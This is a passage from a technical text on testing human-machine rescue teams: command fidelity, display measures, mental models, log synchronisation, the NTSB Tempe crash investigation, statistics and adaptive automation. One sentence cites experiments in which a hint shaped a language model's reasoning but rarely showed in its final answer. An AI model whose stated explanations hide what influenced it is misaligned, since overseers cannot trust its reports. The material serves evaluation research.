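A command can fail at similar points on its way to the robot. Suppose the coordinator enters the command she meant to give in 97% of cases, it reaches the robot in 98% of those, and the software recognises it in 96% of those. The goal the robot adopts matches what she wanted in 85% of the remaining cases, and the robot achieves that goal in 97% of those. About 75% of her commands then produce the result she wanted.

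Many systems confirm a command as soon as the software recognises it. The operator would receive that confirmation for 91% of her commands, and more than one in six of the confirmed commands would still go wrong. A confirmation that restates the goal, such as "collecting the woman in the north stairwell, leaving the man in the corridor", gives her a chance to catch the mistake. Testers can deliberately insert wrong restatements and count how many she corrects.

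A machine can receive every word of a request and still misunderstand what the user wants. *Future Directions in Human Machine Teaming Workshop*, by Laird, Ranganath and Gershman, describes a user who asked Apple's assistant Siri to play a good song. Siri replied that it couldn't find "A Good Song" in the user's music.

To measure whether the robot understood the coordinator's intent, testers can ask her to write down what she wants to achieve, what the robot must not do and when it should give up. She does this before sending the command, and the testers keep her answer from the robot. They then compare her answer with the goal and limits in the robot's log. They also have to watch what the robot does, because in experiments by Jiang and colleagues a new instruction registered in the robots' networks but rarely changed which object they picked up.

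Testers should include situations in which an instruction's words and its purpose call for different actions. Suppose the coordinator sends the robot to the north stairwell for a survivor, who then crawls into the next corridor. A robot that follows only the words arrives at an empty stairwell. In other cases, the literal reading is right. If the coordinator tells the robot to wait at a doorway because the ceiling is unsafe, it must not conclude that she really wants it to hurry. Testers need to count separately how often the robot was too literal and how often it took too much liberty, since a change that reduces one error may increase the other.

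### Observability, predictability and directability

The coordinator also learns about the robot by watching it and reading its display. The *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) groups what a machine must offer its human partner under ten themes. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, produced the guide for system developers. Testers can turn three of its themes into measurements.

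Observability means that the person has suitable insight into what the machine is doing and how the task is progressing. Testers can ask the coordinator at random moments what the robot is doing, how far it has got and what information it is using, then compare her answers with its log. She should be free to consult the display, because the test is of what the display makes available, and testers should record how long she takes. If she gets an answer wrong, they can give a colleague the same screen and unlimited time. If the colleague can't find the answer either, the display is missing something. If the colleague finds it after two minutes, the display has the information but makes it too hard to find during a rescue.

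Predictability extends this to what the machine intends to do and where the situation is heading. Testers can pause the exercise just before the robot makes a choice and ask the coordinator what it will do next. Her accuracy needs a baseline. Suppose the robot continues to the next room at 80% of the pauses, and she predicts its action correctly at 86%. Someone who always answered "the next room" would be right 80% of the time, so she has achieved

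(0.86 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.30,

or 30% of the possible improvement. Pauses at moments when the robot is about to change its plan tell testers more than pauses on a straight corridor. They should also compare her answer with the plan the robot held at the time. If the robot planned to turn left but a falling beam made it turn right, an answer of "left" shows that she understood its plan. High predictability doesn't mean good decisions, because a robot that always goes to the nearest survivor is easy to predict even when it should go to someone else.

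Directability means that people can easily redirect the machine's activities, resources and priorities. McDermott and colleagues argue that people are ultimately accountable for the system's performance and often know things the machine doesn't. People must therefore be able to stop it, change its course, switch its level of autonomy or take over. Testers can give the coordinator a change to make, such as sending the robot to a different survivor, and record how long she takes, how many actions she needs and whether the robot does what she wanted. They should also check for side effects, since a new destination might erase the list of survivors the robot was due to collect next. The test should include changes made at difficult moments, such as when the robot is carrying someone or the radio link is weak.

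### What each member believes about the others

Someone who knows a partner well can often predict what the partner will do without asking. Laird and colleagues present a framework from a July 2019 workshop of 21 researchers in which every person and machine on a team holds three models: one of itself, one of its teammate and one of the team. The first two each contain beliefs, desires, intentions and capabilities, while the team model contains the group's desires and intentions. Team members keep these models up to date through communication and perception.

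The workshop report leaves open how complete the models must be. A coordinator may need only an outline of the robot's goals, or she may need to know how it weighs injuries against distance. The report also warns that people readily attribute human-like intentions to machines, and even to shapes moving on a screen, and can become overconfident about what a machine can do. It doesn't provide a way to score these errors, but testers can compare each model with facts they know independently.

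| Model | What testers ask or record | What they compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator's model of the robot | How often she expects it to open a closed door | Its record in door trials |
| Coordinator's model of herself | How quickly she expects to respond to an alert | Her response times |
| Robot's model of the coordinator | Its estimate of whether she has read the last warning | Her console log, gaze and answers |
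| Robot's model of itself | Its stated chance of reaching a survivor | How often it succeeds |
| Each member's model of the team | Who is responsible for the south stairwell | The agreed plan and the other members' answers |

For facts, the score can be the share of wrong answers, and for abilities, the difference between the expected and actual success rates. If the coordinator expects the robot to open nine doors in ten and it opens six, she overestimates its success rate by 0.3. If she underestimates its success rate at climbing by the same amount, the two errors average to zero, so testers should report them separately. They should also ask her about things the robot can't do, such as hearing a faint cry for help without a microphone, to find out whether she credits it with human abilities.

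The robot's model of itself may be a separate piece of software. *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment* (Schulze, Gallant and colleagues) describes a decision aid that learns from the choices of human experts. A second model predicts, on a scale from 0 to 1, how likely the aid is to be right in each situation. The aid can decide alone when that figure is high and has less autonomy when it is low. Testers can apply the same calibration measures they use for the drone's confidence, but they need to know what counts as right. An aid that has learned to copy experts might report a high chance of agreeing with them when the experts are wrong.

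To measure broader knowledge, Cooke and colleagues asked people to rate, pair by pair, how closely terms such as altitude, zoom and airspeed were related. Software turned each person's ratings into a network that linked the most closely related terms. The researchers compared team members' networks with each other and with a reference network based on data. One way to score the similarity of two networks is to divide the number of links they share by the number that appear in either. If the coordinator's network has 12 links, the reference has 14 and they share nine, the score is 9/17, or 0.53. Testers need both comparisons because two coordinators with the same mistaken view of the drone would have very similar networks.

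In an experiment with 20 teams, neither score changed significantly between the first and fifth missions, although average team performance rose from 174 to 268 out of 1,000. Cooke and colleagues hold that a team's thinking lies more in how its members interact than in the knowledge they share, but *Human–Autonomy Teaming: Definitions, Debates, and Directions* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021) cites research showing that human teams perform better when their mental models match. The 20-team experiment can't settle the matter, partly because the researchers accidentally duplicated one term, left out another and had to discard the affected pairs.

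*Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) divides a shared mental model into a task model, which covers goals and processes, and a team model, which covers roles and expectations. Scoring the two separately is useful because weaknesses in each call for different training. For example, a coordinator may know how to search a building but be wrong about which machine will do it.

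People's ratings of how well their team members understand one another can mislead, though they are easier to collect. In the simulated emergency-response task of *Who/What Is My Teammate?*, people's ratings of their team's shared thinking did not predict the team's performance. *Investigating the Effects of Perceived Teammate Artificiality on Human Performance and Cognition* found that believing a teammate was artificial changed these ratings but had no significant effect on how similar the members' mental models were.

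### Analysing the message log

A message log also shows whether team members provide information before anyone asks for it. Researchers call this pushing information, as opposed to pulling it with a question. According to Lyons and colleagues, human teams whose members volunteer information generally perform better, and the best teams ask fewer questions but still get the information they need. For the rescue team, testers could label each message as a status update, a question, a repeated question, a suggestion or an order.

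Two people should label the same messages to check that the categories are clear. In the third experiment by Cooke and colleagues, observers counted defined behaviours, such as status updates, and rated the quality of teamwork from 1 to 5. Their agreement was 0.77 for the counts but only 0.36 for the ratings, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This is a good reason to rely more on counts of specific behaviours than on general impressions.

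The total number of messages is hard to interpret. In the 20-team experiment, teams that sent more messages tended to perform worse, with a correlation of −0.34, but a correlation this size could easily arise by chance with so few teams. Being in trouble may also cause a team to talk more.

Cooke and colleagues measured timing too. Their teams had to photograph targets from a simulated drone. The navigator first gave the pilot information about the target, the pilot and photographer then negotiated height and speed, and the photographer finally reported whether the picture was good. If these events happen at times I, N and F, then

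coordination score = (F − I) / (F − N).

In a rescue, I could be the moment when the drone reports a survivor's position, N when the coordinator and robot settle on a route, and F when the robot reports that it has reached the survivor. If these happen at 0, 60 and 180 seconds, the score is 180/120 = 1.5. If the coordinator and robot settle on the route at 150 seconds instead, the score is 180/30 = 6. A score below 1 means they chose the route before they had the position. The score depends on order and relative timing, so a team that took ten times as long over every step would get the same score. Testers must therefore also report the total time.

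Cooke and colleagues used this score to compare ten speaking teams with ten typing teams. The typing teams scored significantly lower, but the researchers describe their coordination as different, not worse. The speaking teams performed slightly better in every mission, though the difference wasn't significant. Shorter gaps between sending and reading a message were associated with better performance. This doesn't establish that faster reading helped, because the analysis used several missions from each team, and practice may have both shortened the gaps and improved performance.

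### A software pilot on the team

The second experiment tested whether people communicate differently when they think a teammate is a machine. All the pilots were human, but the researchers told the other two members of ten teams that theirs was synthetic. Those members liked the pilot more and gave more suggestions, 696 compared with 511 in the other ten teams. Cooke and colleagues suggest that people felt a greater need to control a machine. But the difference in suggestions was not significant at the usual 5% level, and 90% of those told that the pilot was synthetic later said they had suspected a human, though the question may have prompted some of them to say so.

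The third experiment used a real software pilot, which the US Air Force Research Laboratory had built on ACT-R, a computer model of human thinking. The pilot had about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. Ten teams worked with the software pilot and ten with an inexperienced human pilot. In another ten, a trained experimenter flew the drone and followed a script for passing on and requesting information at the right time. Each team flew five missions of up to 40 minutes.

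| Average result | Software pilot | Inexperienced human pilot | Trained experimenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Team's mission score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Efficiency in processing targets | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

In 120 earlier test runs with simple simulated partners, the software pilot had scored 889, above the human average. With real people it scored 608, well below the inexperienced pilots. A buyer who had seen only the first score would have expected a better pilot than the teams got.

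Technical faults may explain part of the fall. In four of the 50 missions, the software pilot stopped interacting even when its teammates sent clear messages at the right time. The researchers treated the team scores from those missions as missing and estimated them statistically. That is reasonable in a study of how people and software coordinate, but a tester deciding whether a machine is ready for service should count a failure to respond as a failure of the machine.

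McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018), in *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*, concluded that teams with the software pilot performed as well overall as ordinary human teams but processed targets less efficiently. The difference in overall performance wasn't statistically significant, but with only ten teams of each kind, that doesn't establish that they performed equally well.

Cooke and colleagues report that teams with the software pilot asked for information more than they volunteered it. The counts only partly support this. These teams gave fewer status updates and repeated more requests, but they also asked fewer questions about each other's status: 5.5 in the first mission, compared with 14.2 in teams with an inexperienced human pilot and 17.9 in teams with the experimenter as pilot. By the fifth mission, such questions had become less common in both kinds of human team but not in the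 teams with software, which may mean that members of the software teams never learned to anticipate each other's needs.

The teams also had to deal with surprises, such as a new target. Their odds of success with the experimenter as pilot were about four times those with an inexperienced pilot and about seven times those with the software. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a later review, reports that teams with synthetic agents score significantly lower on this kind of awareness and attributes this to the agents' failure to anticipate. In the third experiment, the software teams did significantly worse than the experimenter's teams, but not significantly worse than teams with an inexperienced pilot.

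The experimenter's results suggest that one member who passes on information at the right time can improve a whole team. But the experimenter also flew better than the other pilots, so the experiment can't separate the effect of good communication from that of good flying. A fairer comparison would test the same software pilot in two settings, volunteering information in one and waiting for questions in the other.

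### How much the machine should disclose

A machine can offer reasons as well as facts. Lyons and colleagues describe an experiment in which software proposed new routes for an unmanned aircraft. When people could see the reason for a proposed change, they complied twice as often, and their compliance no longer depended on how much they trusted the software. They may have judged each proposal by the reason given for it, but compliance alone doesn't show whether they accepted the right proposals.

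Suppose that software makes 100 proposals, of which 80 are right, and that showing its reasons raises the operator's acceptance rate from 40% to 80% for right and wrong proposals alike. Her correct decisions rise from 44 to 68, because the software is usually right. If smoke reduces the number of right proposals to 30, the same explanations reduce her correct decisions from 54 to 38. These illustrative figures show how explanations that make people more likely to accept proposals, without helping them spot errors, can do harm when the software is usually wrong.

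Explanations also take time to read. At 60 alerts an hour and eight seconds per explanation, the coordinator would spend eight minutes of every hour reading them. Keeping track of more of the situation can also take more effort, as it did in the 2023 study of recommender systems. Laird and colleagues warn that a machine teammate can add to a person's workload if that person constantly has to check on it.

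To find the right amount of disclosure, testers can run the same exercise with four displays. One shows only the recommendation, one adds the machine's confidence, one adds a short reason, and one replaces the reason with an uninformative text of the same length. If the uninformative text also makes people accept more advice, they are responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content. Each version should include wrong recommendations with plausible reasons. Testers should compare the acceptance of right and wrong advice, the time to decide, the workload ratings and how well people predict the machine's next action. The coordinators should vary the order of the displays so that practice doesn't favour the last one.

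Some of these tests matter more when the team includes a language model. The software pilot had trouble with varied phrasing, so Cooke and colleagues gave participants a template for their messages. A language model can respond to much freer wording, but a fluent reply may hide a misunderstanding. Testers can send it the same order in several phrasings, with the abbreviations and typing errors of a real emergency, and check whether its plan stays the same. They can also leave out an essential detail, such as which stairwell the coordinator means, and count how often the model asks for it instead of guessing.

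Its explanations also need the planted-remark test. In Young's experiments, the final answers showed signs of a hint much less often than the reasoning did, so a coordinator whose console shows only the answer may not learn what influenced the recommendation.

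## Joining the three records to explain a failure

In an exercise, the ground robot drives down a corridor towards a survivor and breaks through a weak floor. The mission record contains only the line "robot lost, survivor not reached". At least three failures would produce that line. The drone may have flown over the floor without registering the danger. It may have sent a warning that the coordinator never noticed. Or the robot may have stopped on its own and the coordinator wrongly ordered it to carry on. Each failure leaves different traces in the three records.

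| Cause | Machine log | Channel record | Human record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdetection | Floor classed as safe | No warning sent | Nothing for her to notice |
| Missed warning | Floor classed as unsafe, warning sent | Warning on screen, no reply | Her gaze never reaches it |
| Wrong override | Robot halts, then receives an order to continue | Warning on screen, followed by her order | She looks at the warning before giving the order |

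To use these patterns, testers have to put all three records on one timeline. They synchronise the clocks, mark the important events in each record, and align them with the ground truth. They then look for the first departure from what should have happened and test whether correcting it would have prevented the failure.

### Putting the records on one clock

The drone, the robot, the console and the eye tracker each have a clock, and clocks drift apart. The simplest correction uses an event that every device records, such as a flash of light in front of the cameras and a signal sent to the other devices at the same instant. Testers do this at the start and again at the end. If a device reads d₁ at reference time r₁ and d₂ at reference time r₂, then a reading of d corresponds to

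t = r₁ + (d − d₁) × (r₂ − r₁) / (d₂ − d₁).

Suppose the eye tracker's clock reads 2.3 seconds when the reference clock reads 0, and 3,602.7 when it reads 3,600. The tracker records the coordinator glancing at the robot's message at 1,809.6 seconds, which the formula converts to 1,807.1. The console, whose clock agrees with the reference, logs her order at 1,808.9. The order therefore came 1.8 seconds after the glance, although the uncorrected times place it 0.7 seconds before. Without the correction, testers would have concluded that she gave the order without reading the message.

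The formula assumes that the clock drifts at a steady rate, which testers can check with a third flash halfway through. They also need to know what each timestamp refers to. Some software stamps an event when it happens and some when it writes the event to disk, and synchronising the clocks doesn't remove the delay between the two. Filming the console screen beside a reference clock shows how long a message takes to appear after the log records it.

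The shortest interval that matters determines how accurate the clocks must be. If two clocks can each be wrong by e, the measured interval between an event on one and an event on the other can be wrong by 2e. With errors of up to 0.1 seconds, the coordinator's measured interval of 1.8 seconds could truly be between 1.6 and 2.0 seconds, which is accurate enough. If the errors could reach one second, the range would widen to between −0.2 and 3.8 seconds, and testers could no longer be sure that she looked before she acted.

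### Sixteen seconds in a corridor

The next table gives the rest of this illustrative failure, counting from 1,800 seconds on the reference clock.

| Seconds | Event | Record | As it should be? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | Drone flies over the weak floor | Outside camera, plan of the building | Yes |
| 0.8 | Drone classes the floor as unsafe, but places the spot half a metre too far east | Drone log | Small error |
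| 1.1 | Drone warns the robot and the console of an unsafe floor | Drone log | Yes |
| 1.6 | Robot halts at the corridor entrance and asks to take a detour | Robot log | Yes |
| 2.4 | Console merges both messages into one: path blocked, detour takes 90 seconds, accept or continue? | Screen recording | No: the danger is missing |
| 2.4 to 7.1 | Coordinator compares the injuries of two survivors | Eye tracker | Yes |
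| 7.1 | She looks at the request | Eye tracker | Yes |
| 8.9 | She orders the robot to continue | Console log | No: the floor can't bear its weight |
| 9.3 | Robot receives the order and sets off | Robot log | Yes |
| 15.8 | Floor gives way | Outside camera | No |

The testers stop the exercise. Before they tell the coordinator what has happened, they ask her what she thought was in the corridor. She says loose rubble, which the robot had crossed safely twice that morning.

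The drone classified the floor correctly and the operator looked at its message, so the failure was neither a misdetection nor a missed warning in the ordinary sense. That leaves a wrong override, but if the report stopped there, she would be sent for training she doesn't need. Taken alone, the robot's log looks like a record of human error, because it shows a correct halt followed by a human order to proceed. The eye tracker and the console log show a decision made in 1.8 seconds, which looks hasty. The screen recording shows nothing obviously wrong, since the request received an answer. Testers find the lost warning only when they compare what the drone sent with what the console displayed.

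The console reduced the number of alerts, as its developers intended. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) gives this kind of failure as the reason for using System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which maps who controls what. Older methods look for broken components, while this one also looks for unsafe interactions between components that work correctly. Analysts ask whether a control action was missing, was unsafe in itself, came at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or lasted too long or ended too soon. Testers can ask the same questions about each line of a joined timeline. The order to continue was unsafe in itself, whereas an order to stop given at 16 seconds would have been right but too late.

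### Testing the suspected cause

The drone's half-metre error is the earliest departure in the table, but it did not cause the failure. When testers replay the event with the exact position, the robot still halts in the same place and sends the same request. They can also feed the two original messages into the console again and confirm that it always produces the same merged text.

Testers can't replay the coordinator's decision, because she now knows about the floor and would take it into account. To test the human part, they have to repeat the trial with people who haven't seen the situation, and Sparrow and colleagues say that such experiments must include actual operators or close surrogates. Suppose testers recruit 24 coordinators for one trial each and randomly assign them to two versions of the message. With the original wording, 9 of 12 order the robot to continue. With a version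 that names the unsafe floor, 2 of 12 do. If the wording had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur in about 1.2% of such experiments.

Both groups should also be tested in a corridor where loose rubble is the worst hazard, because if the new wording makes people accept every detour, it prevents one failure but causes delays elsewhere. If the two groups had behaved alike, the testers would have had to return to the timeline and examine another possible cause, such as the 4.7 seconds during which the request competed with two injured people for her attention.

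### The Tempe investigation

In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The driving system's log recorded what the software perceived and did. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) combined that log with several other records, and each contained information missing from the others.

| Finding | Record that established it | What that record left open |
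|---|---|---|
| Radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact; the software then classed her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle | Driving system's log | Whether a person could have seen her |
| The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and held back braking for one second | The same log, with Uber's account of the design | Whether the operator was ready to take over |
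| No alert sounded until 0.2 seconds before impact | The same log | Whether she was already looking at the road |
| The operator looked down about 6 seconds before impact and up again about 1 second before | Cabin camera | What she was looking at |
| She was not using the car's tablet | Tablet log | What she was doing instead |
| Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip | Streaming provider's records | Whether she was watching at a given moment |
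| An attentive driver would have had a clear view of the pedestrian | Night-time observations at the site | Whether this driver used it |

The cabin video showed that the operator spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking towards the bottom of the centre console, and that she looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. It could not show whether she was using her phone, which was out of the camera's view. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet, which was part of her job, but the tablet's log contained no interaction during the last 19 minutes. The streaming records supplied a more likely explanation.

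The forward camera was misleading in another way, because the pedestrian appears in its video only about two seconds before impact, as if she had stepped out of darkness. Four days after the crash, under the same street lighting, a police officer driving the car at walking pace could see a colleague standing in for the pedestrian from 194 metres away. The car's radar had first detected the pedestrian at about 107 metres. The officer knew that someone would be there, so 194 metres is a generous estimate of how far away an operator could have seen her, but the NTSB also checked the lines of sight and allowed for the curve before the site. It concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond.

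Some conclusions depend on how accurately two records are aligned in time. The operator looked up roughly 0.8 seconds before the alert sounded, so the alert can't have prompted her to look. If the video and the driving system's log had been misaligned by a second, investigators could have concluded that she was reacting late to the alert. They still couldn't tell, because of a slight communication delay, whether the car had begun its gradual slowdown before the operator took the wheel, 0.02 seconds before impact.

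Investigators could check part of the machine record independently because Volvo, which built the car, had fitted its own recorders. Volvo's data on the car's motion matched Uber's, but investigators had no second source for the classifications. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber supplied a summary of the data and, at the investigators' request, a playback of the sensor output, from which they built the timeline.

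Volvo and Uber then tested the suspected causes in simulation. Uber had switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking while its own system was driving. Volvo simulated the crash with them on, in 20 variations of the pedestrian's path and speed. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to under 10 miles an hour in the other three. Uber simulated the crash with its software from September 2018, which recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. Each company was testing its own product, and Volvo's model assumed perfect sensors. A track test by the British organisation Thatcham Research is better evidence for the Volvo system. A standard car of the same model either avoided a moving dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down considerably.

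An attentive operator, Volvo's braking or better software would therefore probably have prevented the death on its own. Investigators can use the joined record to identify such safeguards, but not to decide which missing one to call the cause. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. That judgement rests partly on events long before the final six seconds. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one, which removed a second observer and gave the remaining operator more to do. No sensor in the car recorded that decision, so testers should keep a dated history of changes to crews, procedures and training alongside the logs.

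### Why 1,000 readings may be worth 33

One failure can justify a repair, but estimating how often something happens takes many events, and test teams usually have few operators. Suppose ten coordinators each receive 100 warnings and together notice 800 of the 1,000. If we treat the warnings as independent, the 95% margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points. That margin is far too small, because after seeing an observant coordinator respond to 99 warnings, we learn little more about her from the hundredth and nothing about her colleagues.

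Let k be the number of people, m the number of readings from each, and ρ the share of all variation in the readings that comes from lasting differences between people. If σ² is the total variance, the variance of the overall average is

σ² × [ρ/k + (1 − ρ)/(km)] = (σ²/km) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The last bracket is the factor by which the variance exceeds that of km independent readings. The effective number of independent readings is therefore

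km / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

With ten people, 100 readings each and an illustrative ρ of 0.3, the test contains the equivalent of 1,000/30.7, or about 33, independent readings. The margin of error grows to about 14 points, and nearer 16 after allowing for the difficulty of estimating how much people differ from a sample of ten. The test would contain 1,000 independent readings only if ρ were zero, and would contain just ten if ρ were 1.

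Collecting more readings from the same people barely helps. With 1,000 warnings each, the effective number is still 33, because it can never exceed k/ρ. Twenty coordinators with 50 warnings each would give about 64 from the same total of 1,000 readings. The problem is easy to overlook with sensors, because a heart monitor can produce 1,000 readings in a quarter of an hour. Even within one person, successive readings resemble each other.

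The number of people matters less when each coordinator tries both versions of a display, because lasting differences between people then cancel out of the comparison. It still matters somewhat, because a display may help some people more than others. Whether coordinators try one version or both, the analysis should treat the person as the unit, for example by calculating one result per coordinator and comparing those.

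### Too many signals, and gaps in the wrong places

A joined record also contains many signals, and some may look unusual before a failure just by chance. Suppose testers examine 40 signals from the minute before a failure, and each is outside its normal range 5% of the time. If the signals vary independently, the chance that at least one looks unusual at any moment is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%, even when nothing has gone wrong. A raised heart rate just before the floor collapsed therefore means little until testers check how often it was raised in comparable minutes when nothing happened.

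The best protection against chance findings is to name in advance a few signals that would support or undermine each suspected cause. Testers who want to search more widely can look for candidate signals in data from half of the coordinators and check them in data from the other half. They can also divide the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, so the threshold for 40 signals would be 0.125%. This correction is stricter than necessary when several signals measure nearly the same thing, and it may miss a real effect in a small test.

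Missing data do the most harm when the gaps coincide with the events of interest. *Building Trust in Autonomous Systems through an Alternative Test Strategy* (Agte, Santos and Marzolf, 2026) describes a flight test in which a radio link captured more than 99.99% of its data. The few gaps coincided with banking manoeuvres, which put the antenna in shadow. A rescue robot could have the same problem in a concrete stairwell. Losing 2% of an hour's data means losing only 72 seconds, but if they all fall within the four minutes the robot spends on the stairs, the log lacks 30% of the hardest part of the mission.

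Testers should therefore report where the gaps fall and calculate how much they could change the result. If the eye tracker worked during 30 of 40 warnings and the coordinator looked at 27 of those, her rate appears to be 90%. She may have looked at all ten of the others or at none, so her true rate lies between 68% and 93%. If the tracker tends to fail when she turns quickly from one screen to another, testers should take the lower part of that range seriously.

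### People who know about the camera

Being observed can change what people do, so even an accurate record of a test may describe behaviour that won't continue afterwards. The Tempe evidence suggests that a camera alone may have little effect, though people may behave differently when they expect somebody to watch. Uber's operators had to check before each trip that the dash cameras worked, so they knew about them, yet the company identified 18 who had broken its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. The count doesn't show how common violations were, because managers rarely reviewed the video, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation.

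After the crash, Uber installed a system that sounded a chime when the operator looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. This may well make operators safer, but data collected with the chime on can't show how attentive they would be without it. The rescue team's testers have to decide whether they want to measure attention with such an alert or without one.

To find out how much observation affects behavior, testers can measure something that needs no observer, such as the time between an alert and the coordinator's reply in the console log, and compare sessions with and without test staff and an eye tracker. If the typical reply took four seconds with staff present and six seconds otherwise, for example, a safety case based on four seconds would be too optimistic. Recording ordinary shifts for some weeks before the test also gives people time to get used to the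 equipment and gives testers a baseline.

### Predicting team failures at design time

Analysts can trace a failure only after it has happened, preferably in an exercise. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes a way to find possible failures while the team is still only a design. Analysts draw a diagram showing the person and the machine each with their own cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. They mark every point where one passes something to the other and ask a standard list of questions at each.

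Some of the questions concern the machine's output: how accurate it is, whether its errors have a pattern, whether it changes when the input is the same or only slightly different, whether it conveys uncertainty, and how the machine performs near the limits of its design. Others concern whether the person uses the output as the designer intended, relies on it for something else, or ignores it. The analysts then trace each possible failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

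Their example is an invented AI system that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. One possible failure is a recommendation that a controller can't understand in time. Working forward from this failure, they find that controllers might learn to ignore the system, or might accept its advice without understanding it. Working back, they find two possible causes, unusual data and a sequence that keeps changing with small changes in the input. They suggest watching for unusual patterns in what operators accept, which a reliance log would already contain.

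For the rescue team, this method could have exposed the merged message before anyone built the console, but only if the diagram was detailed enough. If the analysts had drawn a single arrow from the robot to the coordinator, they would have had no reason to ask what the console does to a message.

Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, trace failures further back, to how work is divided. They sort risks into four stages, from allocating tasks to long-term adoption, and argue that a problem at one stage can cause others later. For example, a person whose only task is to monitor a machine may become complacent and lose track of the situation. Something similar happened after Uber gave one operator the work of two.

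Neither approach has had its predictions tested. Larwood and colleagues illustrate their method on a hypothetical system and report no comparison with failures in a real team. Ahmed and colleagues draw their framework from earlier studies in several fields and leave empirical validation to future work. Both approaches can help a test team decide what to record, but an interaction that passes either analysis may still be unsafe.

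The rescue team could supply some of the missing evidence. Before the first exercise, analysts would list every failure they predict. Testers who haven't seen the list would then trace the failures that occur. If the list has 40 entries and includes 9 of the 12 failures in the exercises, the method has predicted 75% of them, with a 95% confidence interval from about 43% to 95%. The other 31 predictions aren't necessarily wrong, since some may concern rare events. The result also needs to be compared with what experienced coordinators would predict without the diagrams. If they had listed 8 of the same 12 failures when asked what might go wrong, the diagrams would have added very little.

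## Using the measurements while the team is working

The drone sent its warning almost 15 seconds before the rescue robot broke through the weak floor. Testers found afterwards that the console had left out the danger, but software could have compared the same logs at the time and sounded an alarm. Engineers call automation adaptive if it changes what it does, or what it leaves to people, as conditions change.

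Adaptive automation works in a loop. Software uses readings from sensors and logs to estimate the state of the coordinator or the machines, and a rule selects a response. The response then affects the next readings, which makes them harder to interpret. If the console hides half the alerts and the coordinator's heart rate falls, she may have recovered, or she may just have less to do, in which case she could become overloaded again when the alerts return.

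| What changes | Example in the rescue team | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Information shown | The console holds back minor alerts | She misses one that mattered |
| Task allocation | Software answers the robot's routine questions | She doesn't know what it answered |
| Level of autonomy | The robot changes its route without asking | Nobody catches a bad route |
| Prompt to check | The console asks her to open the thermal image | It interrupts something more urgent |
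| Handover | A colleague takes over the robot | The colleague doesn't know the situation |
| Safe stop | The robot halts and waits | It blocks a stairwell or leaves a casualty in smoke |

Adaptation can also give people more to do. According to *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis*, designers proposed giving people occasional small manual tasks because those who only monitor automation soon perform worse.

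### What triggers a change

Some loops respond to the person's condition. *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), a review, describes systems that pass work to a robot when a person's estimated fatigue exceeds a safe limit and return it once the person recovers. Such a loop can react to a problem that doesn't appear in the machines' logs, but it depends on sensor readings that are often consistent with more than one mental or physical state.

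Other loops respond to measurements of the machine. A robot might ask for help whenever its confidence falls below 0.7. This needs no sensors on the coordinator, but the request may arrive while she is dealing with two other requests.

A loop can also use both. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) proposes a policy that decides which judgements to refer to a person from the machine's observations and the person's task load. An illustrative example shows why load matters. The drone has ten doubtful objects and would misjudge each with a probability of 30%. The coordinator's error rate is 3% for each object in her queue, so it is 15% with five objects and 30% with ten. If the drone refers w of them, the expected number of errors is

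0.03w² + 0.3 × (10 − w).

Referring either none or all ten gives 3 errors, while referring five gives 2.25. A policy based only on the drone's confidence would refer all ten and so would not reduce errors.

Keeping the number of referred tasks fixed may also help, because earlier research suggests that a varying load can itself cause stress and fatigue. For this reason, the 2025 paper compares its policy with two that always refer the same number of tasks.

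### Augmented Cognition

The US Air Force began working on adaptive cockpits in the early 1980s with a programme called the Pilot's Associate. Miller and Dorneich (2006) count more than 15 major programmes in at least five countries that used its approach, and conservatively estimate their total cost at $240 million. They regard these systems as predecessors of augmented cognition, which adds measurements of the operator's brain and body.

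DARPA's Augmented Cognition programme promised to increase the amount of information military personnel could manage about tenfold. Its first phase sought only to find out whether sensors could detect changes in mental activity. *DARPA Augmented Cognition Technical Integration Experiment (TIE)* (St. John, Kobus and Morrison, 2003) describes a joint experiment in March 2003 to which 11 research groups brought 20 measures. Participants monitored between 6 and 24 aircraft on a screen and decided which to warn or engage. The researchers varied the number of aircraft, the share that might be hostile, and whether participants also had a verbal memory task.

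Eleven of the 20 measures responded to at least one of these changes. Each measure was tested three times at the 5% level, so even if none of them worked, about three would have appeared to respond. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain all 11.

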